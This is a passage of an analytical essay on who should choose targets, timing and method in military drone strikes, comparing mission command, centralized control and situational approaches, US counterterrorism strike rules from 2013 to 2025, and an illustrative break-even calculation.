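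Two practical difficulties are harder to solve. A brigade that can manage its flights on a quiet day will have forty drones in the air when the enemy attacks, which is when a wrong or late decision does the most harm. Many moving targets also go out of view in less than five minutes, and even five minutes is little time for an officer to understand a scene well enough to overrule a pilot who has watched it for an hour.

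Headquarters can influence crews without approving each flight. Mission Control passes its data to a scheme that awards units points for verified kills and gives the top performers priority access to new equipment. Whoever sets the points can draw crews towards some kinds of target and away from others, and the crews will still feel they are choosing freely.

Co-authors Xen and Matthew Creedican take decentralization furthest. Xen is the pseudonym of a former American special operator who fought alongside Ukrainian forces. The two regard the small drone team as the basic unit of combat power, and they want each soldier to carry enough computing power to analyse the battlefield and make decisions during a communications blackout. They expect that a single controller will eventually direct a squadron of autonomous drones as a tactical commander would. They call their forecast radical and mean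 it as a provocation, so it is better read as a proposal than as a description of current practice.

Writers in this debate have also compared drones with the early tank. In July 2026 the publisher Democura published an essay called "Achtung – Drones!", after *Achtung – Panzer!*, the 1937 book in which the German officer Heinz Guderian called for concentrated and independent armoured forces. Donald Vandergriff, a retired American major and long-time advocate of mission command, responded in August with a commentary under the same main title. Welborn (2026), in *Achtung*, reposted the opening of the commentary, in which Vandergriff praises the essay for looking past technical detail to time, space and the decisive use of force. According to a summary posted with it, drones bring speed and expendable mass but cannot seize and hold ground as people do, so armies should combine drones with decentralized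 leadership.

Guderian's example supports creating a separate drone force more directly than it supports letting crews choose their own means. Ukraine has created such a force, which by Honcharuk's account inflicted about a third of Russia's losses over the past year with 2.5 per cent of Ukraine's troops. However, commanders in a separate branch can still dictate every target to their pilots, while an ordinary infantry battalion may let its pilots decide for themselves.

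### What delegation requires

Supporters of delegation agree that headquarters must still give instructions. McDermott writes that "decentralization without competence produces disorder." Besides flying well, a drone pilot must be able to tell an ammunition truck from an ambulance in a poor image, judge how far the blast will reach, and see when a tempting attack would ruin someone else's plan.

Dempsey wanted schools and exercises to expose officers to confusion and brief opportunities, and to reward those who acted well. McDermott wants exercises in which communications collapse and reports from the front contradict the digital map. Instructors could create both conditions for a drone company in an afternoon by cutting its link to brigade ten minutes before the strike and then driving a second vehicle up beside the target.

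Competent crews can still choose badly if they do not know why the attack matters. The Joint Staff paper advises commanders to talk regularly with the levels above and below them, since an officer in the field may not share the political outlook of the national leadership. It also recommends testing a statement of intent on a few readers before issuing it, because subordinates may not understand it as the commander meant it. Commanders should also specify which risks they accept and who may take them. At the river crossing, the brigade commander might allow the drone company to lose ten drones without asking him, but require a call before any strike within 200 metres of the farmhouses.

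In *Put the Commander back in Commander's Intent*, Captain Bill Shafley complains that the intent in naval operations is rarely understandable, let alone something a subordinate can act on. He blames staffs who fill it with standard headings and jargon that look tidy on a slide. A crew that loses contact with only "acceptable level of risk: moderate" to go on is free to choose its means but has no guidance for choosing them.

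Supporters mention trust most often as a condition for delegating. Dempsey wanted commanders to trust their subordinates "but not blindly", and a senior officer quoted by the Joint Staff also distinguished earned trust from blind trust. Commanders would therefore delegate unevenly. An experienced pilot might choose among several trucks, while a newcomer chose only the moment and angle of attack. Another officer quoted by the Joint Staff warned, "You can't surge trust." This is difficult in wartime, because a drone unit that grows quickly or loses many people will keep receiving pilots its commander barely knows.

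Finally, commanders have to tolerate honest mistakes. Dempsey thought that a subordinate's error could help build mission command if the subordinate had shown responsible initiative and followed the commander's intent. This is much harder to accept when a pilot has killed a family in a car he mistook for a military one than when he has lost a drone by trying a new route, and Dempsey does not say how serious a mistake commanders should tolerate. If they forgive only minor mistakes, pilots will learn to ask for approval whenever a decision is difficult.

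### When the crew is no nearer than headquarters

The claim that people nearby notice more applies better to an infantry officer in a trench than to a drone pilot watching a screen. Xen and Creedican report that the drone crews of Ukrainian infantry battalions work 3 to 10 kilometres from the front. Specialized drone battalions work 10 to 20 kilometres behind it and usually strike at ranges of up to 80 kilometres, and deep-strike teams hit targets more than 1,500 kilometres away. Headquarters can often see the same images as the crew, as it can with a Reaper. Andrew Hill and Heath Niemi based much of their critique of mission command on the possibility that the senior commander is better informed than the subordinate.

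McGeehan supports leaving the means to operators and field officers, but accepts that a commander at a distant fusion centre, where several streams of intelligence come together, may have a better overall view than the commander on the ground. He thinks detailed control can suit a remotely piloted aircraft that needs constant redirection, for instance to get a better look at a developing situation or to tell friend from foe.

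A pilot's attention to a scene can matter as much as his distance from it. A pilot who has followed one road since midnight may recognize the farmer who drives out each morning at five, while the duty officer has looked at twenty feeds for a minute each. The pilot also knows how his battery, his signal and the wind are behaving. He therefore has a good claim to choose the method and timing and to call the attack off. His knowledge is less useful for choosing the target, because an intercepted call or an agent's report can outweigh anything on the video.

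McDermott's point that a battlefield can become more transparent without becoming more understandable also supports this case less than it might seem to. His examples concern what a symbol on a digital map does not show about a commander's own troops, such as whether a company's leader has slept or whether its soldiers trust their replacements. These are good reasons to ask a drone company what it can manage that night, but they do not make its pilots better judges of what a truck is carrying.

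Supporters can also propose sending the crew the information it lacks. Honcharuk worked with Aerorozvidka, the volunteer group that helped create Ukraine's Delta battlefield system, and he describes the group's guiding conviction as pushing information out to those who act on it. If the pilot can read the intercepted call, headquarters loses its main advantage. Secrecy limits this, because an intelligence service may not want the transcript of a tapped call in a dugout that the enemy could capture. The service could still tell the crew to leave that truck alone without explaining why.

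The objection mostly succeeds for a large drone with a dependable link and hours to spare. The case for leaving the means to operators and field officers is strongest when drones are small, exposures are short and radios are jammed.

### Praise without practice

Officers who recommend mission command often fail to practise it. POGO's *Essay Don Vandergriff on Myth of Mission Command* introduces Vandergriff's criticism with a complaint about micromanagement and careerism in the upper ranks. McGeehan doubts that commanders who will not delegate to people will delegate to machines. He retells Martin van Creveld's description of Vietnam, where a company commander in a firefight might have his battalion, brigade and division commanders circling at successive heights in helicopters, each wanting an explanation by radio. Drone video lets more people watch and question field commanders in this way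 from their desks.

Officers' failure to follow mission command does not show that the principle is wrong, and its supporters can explain the failure. King thought senior officers feared that a subordinate's mistake would hurt their own chances of promotion. McGeehan also blames round-the-clock news coverage and a refusal to tolerate error. An officer who intervenes protects himself immediately, but the damage to his subordinates' initiative appears later, perhaps under another commander.

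The objection is more serious as a prediction. If King complained in 1941 about habits that McGeehan still saw more than seventy years later, an army that adopts mission command for its drones may well get a half-hearted version. Its pilots would have the formal right to choose but would keep calling brigade because they would expect blame for choosing wrongly. They would lose the truck as often as under directed control, and no one at brigade would have prepared to decide for them.

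Vandergriff (2026) argues in *Developing the Technology to Enable Maneuver Warfare and Mission Command* that culture matters more than equipment. He cites the capture of Venezuela's president by American special forces in January 2026 as a success for decentralized small units. Elite troops are the easiest case for decentralization because selection and long training have already given them most of the competence and trust it requires, so a conscript drone company would be a better test.

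The way a headquarters is organized can prevent some of the interference that urging commanders to delegate has not. The Joint Staff paper describes a commander who deliberately kept his headquarters small so that his staff had no spare capacity to take over subordinate units' jobs. It also warns against adding reports and control measures to try to track everything. A drone brigade could apply the same idea by sending headquarters only some of its video. This would keep the duty officer from directing every mission, but also from stopping a bad attack that he could not see.

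## The case for directing the means from headquarters

Supporters of directed control argue that a headquarters with all of a drone crew's information and more should usually choose the target, and often the weapon and timing too. Besides the crew's video, headquarters may have an intercepted call, an agent's report, a map of every friendly unit nearby and a lawyer to consult. Supporters also point out that units have to share drones, airspace and radio frequencies, and that a strike can do political damage the crew cannot foresee.

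### What the video does not show

Suppose the driver of the truck at the river crossing is an informer, or the intelligence service has been listening to his phone for months. A crew that could see the truck perfectly would not know this, and would destroy a source worth far more than a load of ammunition. Headquarters could tell the crew in advance to leave the truck alone, but only if someone had foreseen that the crew might strike it. If every target needs approval, the crew's plan reaches people who know about the source, even when nobody foresaw the problem.

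The political effects of a strike can be just as hard for a drone crew to see. Hill and Niemi (2017) argue in *The Trouble with Mission Command* that local commanders would be naive to expect freedom of action when a bad decision could lead to nuclear war, as during the naval blockade of the Cuban missile crisis. They add that social media appear to be making tactical decisions more strategically important. Few drone strikes carry such stakes, but a crew can't always tell which ones do, because a truck carrying a foreign adviser looks like any other truck.

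The crew may also know too little to judge whether a strike is legal. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. The pilot can see the farmhouse, but he may not know how much the dawn attack depends on stopping this load. The brigade staff do know, and they can consult a lawyer. An analyst with last week's footage might notice that the same truck brings bread to the village every morning. No army has enough lawyers and analysts to put one of each with every FPV team.

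All of this bears on the choice of target and whether to abort, but it gives a staff officer no particular reason to choose the angle of approach.

### Sharing drones, airspace and frequencies

If a brigade has one bomber drone with a thermal camera and three companies want it at 02:00, each company commander can judge how badly he needs it, but only brigade headquarters can compare the three requests. American airmen centralized control of aircraft in the Second World War for much the same reason. The argument is strong for Reapers, reconnaissance drones and experienced pilots, but weak for FPV drones, which armies use up by the thousand.

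Crowding is a problem even when drones are cheap. Two pilots who transmit video on the same channel can ruin each other's picture, and one unit's jammer may bring down a neighboring unit's drones. Drones also share the air with shells and helicopters. Someone has to allot channels, heights and times, and tell the jammer crew when to switch off. The large number of flights makes this kind of central control more necessary, although supporters of delegation cite the same number as a reason against central approval.

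A brigade can do most of the coordination of drone flights with a schedule. It might give one company a radio channel and the airspace below 100 metres from 02:00 to 02:20, and let the company decide what to attack during that time. The need for coordination therefore justifies some central control over timing and method, but hardly any over the choice of target.

### Hill and Niemi's critique of mission command

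Andrew Hill, a professor at the U.S. Army War College, and Heath Niemi, an Army colonel, object to making delegation the starting point, though they do not claim that headquarters should always decide. In their view, American officers were asking how to command while delegating as much as possible, when they should have asked how to command in the circumstances they faced. They mainly criticised Army doctrine that presented mission command as an entire philosophy. The Army's 2019 manual partly addressed this criticism by making mission command one approach to command and control, but the manual still favours delegation by default.

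Hill and Niemi begin with history because Army doctrine claimed that past patterns pointed to the advantages of mission command. They reply that the Macedonian phalanx and the Roman maniple depended on men keeping formation and would have failed if parts of them had made independent decisions. Maurice of Orange and Gustavus Adolphus later drilled their troops to fire muskets in mass and controlled them more tightly in battle, often with decisive success. New technology has sometimes favored delegation and sometimes control. The Roman example is weaker than they suggest, since Polybius, whom they quote on Hannibal, thought the Romans beat the phalanx partly because their soldiers could also fight in small detachments or alone. Hill and Niemi's conclusion still holds, because they claim only that both ways of commanding have worked, depending on the technology, the situation and the enemy.

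They accept that plans must change as enemies adapt, but not that the faster side wins. They say George Custer was exercising mission command when he led his men to destruction at the Little Bighorn. A commander can also gain time by slowing the enemy. Fabius saved Rome from Hannibal by avoiding decisive battles, and special operations teams have learned to isolate a target and then set their own pace. A Reaper crew circling a house that nobody can leave unseen has the same advantage, but an FPV pilot does not when a truck is about to disappear into a wood, because neither he nor his headquarters can keep the truck in the open.

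Supporters of mission command also argue that no technology has ever overcome the fog of war, but Hill and Niemi suggest that one still could. They distinguish situational awareness, which is knowing what is happening, from situational understanding, which is knowing why it is happening and what to do about it. Sensors and networks are making awareness widely available. A distant staff may have more of it than the unit in the field, because soldiers cannot see radio emissions or a cyberattack.

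Hill and Niemi call it an uncomfortable fact that understanding remains scarce. A few officers are brilliant, a few are fools, and "Most muddle through." An army that delegates widely will therefore get decisions of very uneven quality, however clearly its commanders explain their intent. Networks could let the officers with the best judgement decide more cases, but Hill and Niemi think an unthinking commitment to mission command prevents this.

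Good judgement is rare among generals too, and the officer on night duty at brigade is unlikely to have it. The argument works only if an army can recognize good judgement and put the people who have it where the decisions are made. Hill and Niemi offer no evidence that armies do this reliably. They are more persuasive about groups of specialists. When the Apollo 13 astronauts needed to improvise an air filter, engineers on the ground worked out how to do it. Analysts at headquarters could similarly help with a vehicle that no pilot has seen before. Hill and Niemi admit that solutions can also come from soldiers in the field. In Normandy, one soldier thought of fitting steel prongs to a Sherman tank to break through hedgerows, his commander let him try it, and the modification soon became standard.

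Delegation can also make an army less coordinated. Advocates claim that units with a shared understanding of the mission can act as if someone were coordinating them centrally. Hill and Niemi reply that bees and starlings do this because they follow a few simple rules. Drone crews in a confused battle have no such rules, so four of them may attack the first truck in a convoy while nobody attacks the second. Tighter control would spread the drones out, though it would also reduce the variety of attacks, which is useful when the usual attack has stopped working and nobody yet knows what to try instead.

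Hill and Niemi expected fully automated systems to appear first at the tactical level, where linked robots would decide and act together at machine speed. To intervene, an officer near the fighting would have to process information faster than the machines and then redirect them without disrupting their coordination. Hill and Niemi considered this highly unlikely, so they expected meaningful human control to move up the chain of command.

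This shows that people must act earlier, before the machines start, but not necessarily at a higher level of command. A company officer can set the area, permitted targets and time limit for a group of drones as well as a general can. In the Ukrainian multi-drone system, the operator himself marks the area. Control would move up only if senior commanders kept the right to set those limits, perhaps because a single mistake in them could affect fifty drones.

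Hill and Niemi also dismiss the argument that delegation is good for officers' morale, writing that "defeat and death are even worse for morale." They would give each decision to whoever can make it best in the time available, at any level of command.

### American rules for strikes outside war zones

Since 2013, the United States has had formal presidential rules for strikes on suspected terrorists outside war zones. It changed them in 2017, 2022 and 2025. The rules cover raids and attacks by any aircraft, but people know them mainly as drone rules. Under the strictest versions, the decision to target one person could go up to the president.

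President Barack Obama's version, *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), required approval at two stages. An agency that wanted to carry out strikes, in practice the Pentagon or the CIA, first had to write an operational plan stating the objectives, the legal basis, how long the authority would last, and which strike and surveillance assets the agency might use. Lawyers and senior officials reviewed the plan, and the president decided whether to approve it.

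The agency then nominated people by name, and its profile of each person had to note gaps and contradictions in the intelligence. The National Counterterrorism Center, which pools intelligence from across the government, assessed each nomination. Deputies from eight departments and other bodies considered, among other things, whether the attack would expose an intelligence source or damage American interests in the region. The head of the agency could then approve the target if the relevant cabinet-level officials agreed unanimously and the president had been told. He could not delegate this power. If the officials disagreed, or if the target was an American, the president decided. For targets such as vehicle bombs and explosives stores, the agency used an internal process described in its plan.

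Before attacking an approved target, the agency also needed near certainty, except in extraordinary circumstances, that the right person was present and that no non-combatant would be hurt. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* cites a leaked study showing that in 2011 and 2012, before these rules, commanders needed approval from seven decision-makers, including the president, for strikes in Yemen and Somalia, and a single dissent stopped the operation.

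President Donald Trump replaced Obama's guidance with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). Agencies now submitted "operating principles" for anything from one operation to a persistent campaign, stating what level of command would approve attacks. The president had to approve the targeting of any group that the United States was not already targeting, and certain other cases that censors have partly blacked out. Otherwise the deputies could give final agreement. Proposals no longer had to distinguish between named high-value individuals and other targets, so Washington could approve a group and a level of command and let an officer at that level choose the person. The rule of near certainty about civilians remained. Agencies had 14 days to report on a completed operation, whereas Obama had required a first report within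 48 hours.

President Joe Biden tightened the rules in October 2022. The Associated Press reported then that adding a suspect to the target list required presidential approval. Obama's guidance had let an agency head approve a name if every other official agreed, but the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* removed that option. The president also had to approve a separate plan for each country. To attack anyone or anything not on the list, agencies needed an exception, which he could grant in advance as part of a country plan.

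Kokotakis (2023) reported that the memorandum applied everywhere except Iraq and Syria, and that drone operators had to obtain the president's permission to strike suspected militants. For a person on the list, that permission normally lasted until the next annual review, and until then an agency could attack the person under its country plan without asking the president again. Biden also exempted self-defence, including the defence of foreign partners under attack. According to CBS News, the regional military command typically authorized defensive strikes without seeking White House approval.

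The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) confirms that Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on 30 January 2025 and restored his own 2017 rules. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the leaders of U.S. Africa Command in Germany and signed a directive that loosened executive oversight of airstrikes. CBS News could not establish whether other commands received the same directive. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that commanders could now strike without case-by-case approval from Washington.

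In *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes*, Ceder (2025) reports a broader account from an unnamed defence official, who said high-ranking officers could fire without White House approval if the target already had an official terrorist designation. The published 2017 rules are stricter because they require a targeted group to be fighting the United States or to pose a continuing, imminent threat. Either Hegseth's directive went further than the rules Trump had restored, or the official simplified them.

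In February 2026, the White House still described the 2017 rules as the framework for such strikes. In May, Associated Press' *Trump’s new counterterrorism strategy makes targeting Western Hemisphere cartels the top priority* (2026) reported on a new strategy that moved drug cartels to the top of the country's list of enemies. The president is still involved in major decisions, even though commanders have looser rules. According to the White House, Trump himself ordered the strikes on alleged drug traffickers at sea that began in September 2025.

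The rules treat the five choices very differently:

| Choice | 2013 | 2017, restored in 2025 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Agency head with unanimous cabinet-level agreement, or the president | Whoever holds approval at the level stated in the operating principles | The president, by name |
| Drone and weapon | Agency chooses from the types of asset in its plan | No list in the published text | Agency chooses from the types of asset in its plan |
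| Timing | Agency, while its authority lasts | Agency, while its authority lasts | Agency, normally until the next annual review of names |
| Method | Agency | Agency | Agency |
| Abort | Normally compulsory without near certainty about the target and the safety of non-combatants | Normally compulsory without near certainty about the safety of non-combatants; censors blacked out the standard for the target | Normally compulsory without near certainty about the target and the safety of non-combatants |

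Even under Biden, Washington chose the target and set conditions for aborting the attack, but left its timing and method to the Pentagon or the CIA. A general there might still have dictated the timing and method to the crew. Under Obama's guidance, reviews were not meant to interfere with traditional command and control inside the agencies.

Strikes of this kind suit directed control unusually well, because there are relatively few of them and officials can study a target for weeks.

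### Tactical generals

P. W. Singer, an American analyst of military technology, warned in 2009 that drones were producing "tactical generals", senior officers who use live video to make decisions that belong to people far below them. In his best-known example, a four-star general watched a compound through a Predator drone's camera for two hours, ordered the strike, and then chose the size of the bomb. Singer worried that generals who do a captain's work would neglect their own.

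A defender of directed control can justify much of what the general did. If the strike might kill civilians and embarrass an ally, a senior officer should perhaps decide whether it goes ahead. The size of the bomb matters too, because it may determine whether the house next door is left standing. But a weapons specialist could have chosen the bomb at least as well, leaving the general those two hours to command other forces, which nobody else could do. Directed control needs rules about which decisions are referred up to which officer. Without them, whoever happens to be watching will make those decisions.

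Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, describe the same danger for a whole system of command. In their account, the commander of the 7th Panzer Division made his own decisions during the German invasion of France in 1940, whereas the entire chain of command above the 1st Marine Division watched its advance on Baghdad from afar in 2003. The Marine division kept its autonomy only because its superiors chose not to use the control their network gave them. In Afghanistan, the theatre commander often had to approve targets even for squad and platoon operations.

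Simonetti and Tripodi fear that the commander will change from a coach who guides a team into a chess player who moves the pieces. They expect intermediate headquarters to lose their role, and political leaders to bypass their own staff because a screen or a computer's recommendation seems to give them enough information. Hill and Niemi also expect automation to move decisions up the chain of command, but they see this as an opportunity. Simonetti and Tripodi worry that leaders who can use force quickly and at little apparent risk may start wars more readily.

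The possibility that leaders will bypass their staff is a serious concern for this case, because one of the main reasons for deciding at headquarters is that lawyers and analysts are there. A president who orders a strike based on the video alone takes the decision away from the crew without adding any expertise. The rules of 2013 and 2022 addressed this concern by requiring lawyers and intelligence analysts to review a target before it reached the person who decided.

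Even a compulsory review does little if the reviewers are afraid to object. CBS News noted that Hegseth issued his directive at about the same time as the administration dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Hegseth said he wanted no "roadblocks to orders given by a commander-in-chief" and the best possible lawyers in each service. Whether or not his reasons were good, lawyers who have just seen their superiors dismissed may hesitate to call a strike unlawful.

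### Delay

The official who spoke to Ceder said that military leaders blamed the previous White House's involvement for slow responses to targets that might soon escape. A National Security Council spokesman also complained of "Biden-era bureaucracy" in the Washington Examiner's *Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes* (2025). Neither said how many targets were lost, so the size of the problem is unknown.

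Defenders of central approval can reply that most of the delay comes before the attack. An agency may wait weeks to get a name on the list, but after that nobody has to call the White House when the person is found. Both Obama and Biden provided a faster route to the president for urgent cases, and troops under attack did not have to use it.

The remaining case is a person whom analysts identify only today and who will be gone in ten minutes. A general who is already watching can decide faster than the president can, even through an expedited call, but the general is also most likely to be wrong when rushed like this. A senior defence official told CBS News that the 2025 rules could weaken terrorist groups faster, but that they inherently raised the risk of flawed decisions and unintended civilian deaths. He was describing his own department's policy, so he had no obvious motive to exaggerate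 the risk.

Advance approval is also the only form of directed control that still works under jamming, because a brigade can give its crews a list of approved targets before the link fails. But the brigade cannot approve an attack on a truck that appears afterwards, and if it has forbidden attacks on unlisted targets, the crews must let the truck pass.

### The false confidence that video gives

Live video can make a distant commander overconfident. Simonetti and Tripodi write that technology has made war seem more certain and precise than it is. A general who watches a drone's feed sees the same blurred figure as the pilot, from the same angle. If ten people at headquarters watch it too, they add much less than ten independent checks, since a shadow that looks like a rifle to the pilot may well look like one to all of them. The general's presence may even make matters worse, because a junior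 analyst with doubts must now contradict him.

Headquarters can guard against this by requiring other kinds of evidence. Under the procedure CBS News describes for 2011 and 2012, two independent forms of intelligence had to confirm that the target belonged to an approved terrorist organization, and there could be no contradictory intelligence. Analysts can meet that standard for a man they have followed for a month, but seldom for a truck that appeared ninety seconds ago. A brigade that has only the pilot's video has no better basis for choosing than the pilot does.

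## The case for deciding by situation

Supporters of a third position argue that neither mission command nor directed control should be an army's default, because a brigade may have information beyond the pilot's video one night and none the next. They want commanders to judge who can best make each choice in each operation, and to reconsider when conditions change.

Army and Marine Corps doctrine already lets commanders mix mission command and directed control. Under Army doctrine, a commander needs a reason to restrict a drone crew's freedom. Deciding by situation would also require him to have a reason for granting that freedom.

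### Flexive command

Hill and Niemi call their alternative to mission command "flexive command". A commander asks four questions about an operation and moves control up or down the chain of command according to the answers. Hill and Niemi separately list the factors that favor each direction. The table matches these factors to the questions and adds the opposite case where Hill and Niemi give only one side.

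| Question | Reasons to decide near the fighting | Reasons to decide higher up |
|---|---|---|
| What is the decision cycle like? | Events move fast, without pauses, and nobody can slow them; many operations run at once | The pace is slow or controllable; there are few operations |
| How complex are the problems? | Much of the relevant detail never reaches headquarters; units must keep adapting | The problem is new and needs specialists; learning by mistake is expensive |
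| How costly is communication? | Messages arrive late, garbled or without the detail that matters | Messages arrive in time, accurate and complete |
| What would failure lead to? | Damage stays local | Damage is strategic or political |

Hill and Niemi explain the decision cycle by comparing two sports. American football stops after every play, so a coach can choose the next one, but soccer play is continuous, so the players must decide for themselves. A series of planned raids on a depot resembles football because the staff can reconsider between raids, while defending a trench against an assault is more like soccer.

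Complexity can favour headquarters, whose analysts are better placed to identify an unfamiliar vehicle, or the pilot, who may know many relevant facts that nobody has transmitted. When one attack involves both kinds of complexity, the commander can split the five choices, so that headquarters identifies the vehicle and the pilot decides when and how to approach it.

Communication can also fail when the radio works. A pilot may promptly and accurately report "one truck, stopped by the culvert" but leave out the two children standing behind it. An officer relying on that report could then approve a strike without knowing the children are there.

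The four questions do not settle every case. If a minister's car appears for two minutes in an area with heavy jamming, the short window and poor communication are reasons to let the crew decide, but the political consequences are a reason to leave the decision to headquarters. Hill and Niemi do not say which factors should count more, and they admit that their concept "makes few simple prescriptions".

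### Command and control agility

Related research treats the choice as something to revise during an operation. NATO's *C2 Agility* defines agility as the ability to bring about, cope with or exploit changes in circumstances. *C2 by Design* (Alberts, Conley and colleagues, 2015), a handbook from an American research centre, the Institute for Defense Analyses, applies the idea to command. It describes any way of commanding by three variables: who may make which decisions, who deals with whom, and who receives which information.

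A brigade can therefore change how it commands without changing who decides. If it starts sending intercepted calls to its drone crews, the crews keep the same authority but make better choices. If it lets two companies talk to each other directly, they don't need an order from above to avoid attacking the same truck.

Conley (2013), in *Operationalizing Mission Command*, gives an example from the 2001 battle of Mazar-e Sharif in Afghanistan. An American special forces team shared some decisions with General Abdul Rashid Dostum, an Afghan ally whom no American commanded. The team also spoke directly to the air operations centre and radar aircraft, and received saddles and horse feed through a modern supply system. Conley contrasts this with the usual military habit of adapting an organization to its leader's preferences. In her view, the situation should determine the approach. A force needs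 to know how it currently commands, notice when conditions have changed enough to matter, and adjust in time.

Alberts and colleagues support the theory with nine historical cases, seven successes and two failures. At Trafalgar in 1805, Nelson gave his captains wide authority beforehand in case they could not see or understand his signals. In 1914 the German army kept to a method that assumed its formations shared the same picture of events. They did not, and keeping to the method may have helped French and British forces escape defeat at the Battle of the Frontiers. The researchers chose the cases to illustrate the theory and did not count commanders who changed their method and lost, so the cases cannot test it.

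### A break-even calculation

Neither theory shows how much of a gain in accuracy would justify a given delay. The following calculation illustrates the tradeoff with invented numbers.

Let V be the value of a correct strike and C the cost of a wrong one. Let e_L be the share of strikes that would be wrong if the crew decided locally, and e_H the share that would be wrong if headquarters decided. Finally, let p be the chance that the target escapes while the crew waits for an answer. An immediate strike is worth V(1 − e_L) − C·e_L on average. The crew should refer the decision upward when waiting is worth more:

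(1 − p) × [V(1 − e_H) − C·e_H] > V(1 − e_L) − C·e_L

Suppose a correct strike has a value of V = 10 and a mistaken one does harm of C = 100. The error rate is e_L = 5 per cent when the crew decides and e_H = 2 per cent when headquarters does. The crew's own strike is then worth 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 on average. A strike that headquarters approves is worth 9.8 − 2 = 7.8, provided the target is still there. The two options break even when p, the chance that the target escapes during the wait, is 1 − 4.5/7.8, or about 0.42. The crew should ask headquarters if that chance is below 42 per cent, and otherwise strike at once.

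If both values are negative, nobody should strike. If only the crew's value is negative, the crew should ask however likely the target is to escape, because the alternative is to let it go anyway. With the other numbers unchanged, the cost of a wrong strike moves the break-even point a long way:

| Cost of a wrong strike (C) | Value if the crew decides | Value if headquarters decides in time | What the crew should do |
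|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.5 | 9.4 | Ask if p is below 0.10 |
| 50 | 7.0 | 8.8 | Ask if p is below 0.20 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 7.8 | Ask if p is below 0.42 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 6.8 | Ask if p is below 0.71 |
| 200 | −0.5 | 5.8 | Always ask |
| 500 | −15.5 | −0.2 | Do not strike |

The answer depends equally on how much more accurate headquarters is than the pilot. If headquarters has an error rate of 4 per cent instead of 2, the break-even point in the original example falls from 0.42 to 0.20. If headquarters has only the pilot's video and makes the same mistakes, the break-even point falls to zero, so any risk of losing the target is a reason not to wait.

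Supporters of delegation and of central direction can both be right about the cases they have in mind, because they assume different values for these quantities.

The calculation has serious limits. Armies seldom know their error rates, least of all for a new crew or a new type of target. A single number for C also puts the deaths of a family and the loss of a truck on the same scale, and no value of V makes it lawful to attack civilians deliberately. The U.S. Navy's *NWP 3* (2021), a manual on fleet warfare, quotes Admiral King's 1944 remark that calculating risk is "not reducible to a formula". Under the manual, senior commanders should give subordinates risk guidance good enough to base decisions on. For a drone crew, that guidance would probably be a sentence on which mistakes matter most.

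### Three missions

Suppose two enemy vehicles are crossing a field towards a trench at midday, with nobody else in sight. Neither the pilot nor brigade can slow events down, and several attacks are under way at once. A mistake would usually waste an FPV drone and only occasionally hurt someone on the pilot's own side, so C might be 20. The crew should ask only if the target has less than about a 10 per cent chance of escaping. An answer takes ninety seconds, and a vehicle exposed for under a minute will nearly always be gone by then, so the pilot should choose the target, timing and method himself.

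Half an hour later the defenders start falling back across the same field. Muddy soldiers look much alike from above, so the pilot's error rate rises to perhaps 12 per cent, and C rises to 100 because a wrong strike now probably kills his own side. His strike is worth 8.8 − 12 = −3.2, so he should hold fire until someone who knows where the defenders are confirms the target. The better arrangement has changed even though the crew, the drone and the objective are the same.

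For a strike on a named person in a city, the values are different, say V = 50 and C = 1,000. A crew working from video picks the wrong person 10 per cent of the time, so its strike is worth 45 − 100 = −55. A headquarters with informants and intercepted calls is wrong 2 per cent of the time, so its strike is worth 49 − 20 = 29. The crew must therefore ask headquarters, even if the man is about to drive away. If headquarters were wrong 5 per cent of the time, its strike would be worth −2.5, and it should refuse permission. Headquarters should therefore choose the target and probably the weapon. The crew should still choose the exact moment and have the power to abort, because a child may walk into view after the approval arrives.

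The third mission is a raid by thirty one-way drones on a fuel depot 500 kilometres away. The depot will still be there tomorrow, so waiting does almost no harm. The drones need routes around air defences, and only the staff know what else will be flying that night. Headquarters should choose the target, the drones, the time and most of the route. It also has to decide before launch under what conditions the drones should turn back, because it may lose contact with them on the way. But if the target is a missile launcher that moves every few hours, a staff that fixes its position at noon may send the drones to a place the launcher has left by midnight. Someone with current information on the launcher's position then has to decide late in the mission where to send them.

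### Pilots or command centres

Researchers have asked the same question about larger drones. The U.S. Air Force plans to build more than 1,000 collaborative combat aircraft, unmanned aircraft that fly alongside fighters. In *Cockpit or Command Center?*, a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, Benjamin Jensen and three American colonels considered whether the fighter pilot or a command centre on the ground should direct them. They weighed the ability to react to sudden changes (tactical responsiveness) against the ability to concentrate many forces on one objective (operational effectiveness). They then worked through three campaigns in a fictional war against an equally strong enemy.

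In the campaign for control of the air, they favour giving the pilot control of the drones when fighters go looking for enemy aircraft. In their example, two F-35s fly with four drones each, and the leader learns that the enemy has more aircraft than expected. She orders the drones to jam and harass the enemy aircraft while the two fighters pull back and regroup. Defence against missiles and aircraft over a wide area calls for more central control, because a commander has to coordinate ships, ground launchers and aircraft.

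For attacks on supply lines, they favour control by the command centre, because planners must select targets carefully and combine drones with long-range missiles, for instance by having drones escort a salvo of cruise missiles. They make an exception when aircraft search an area for mobile targets, and say the flight leader should then direct the drones. When aircraft support troops in contact with the enemy, a controller on the ground with those troops may take over the drones.

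The exceptions suggest that the type of campaign is too coarse a guide. The argument for letting the command centre decide, in both air defence and attacks on supply lines, is that many units must be coordinated, while the argument for letting the pilot decide in searches for mobile targets is that their locations are unknown. The same reasoning applies to the distinction between a depot and a moving missile launcher.

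The CSIS argument rests on reasoned judgement. Jensen and his colleagues did not simulate the campaigns or compare losses under the two arrangements, and they call for war games and exercises to do so. They also assume that both sides can still support their forces from space and through cyberspace, which favours the command centre because it needs a link to drones hundreds of miles away.

In one scenario, a squadron of F-35s is hunting enemy fighters with its drones when a command post learns that a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away is in danger. If the drones can operate apart from the flight leader, the command post can send them to protect that aircraft, leaving the F-35s to continue their mission at greater risk. This may well be the right decision, but a pilot whose drones can be reassigned at any moment has to plan for the possibility of losing them.

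### Command by negation

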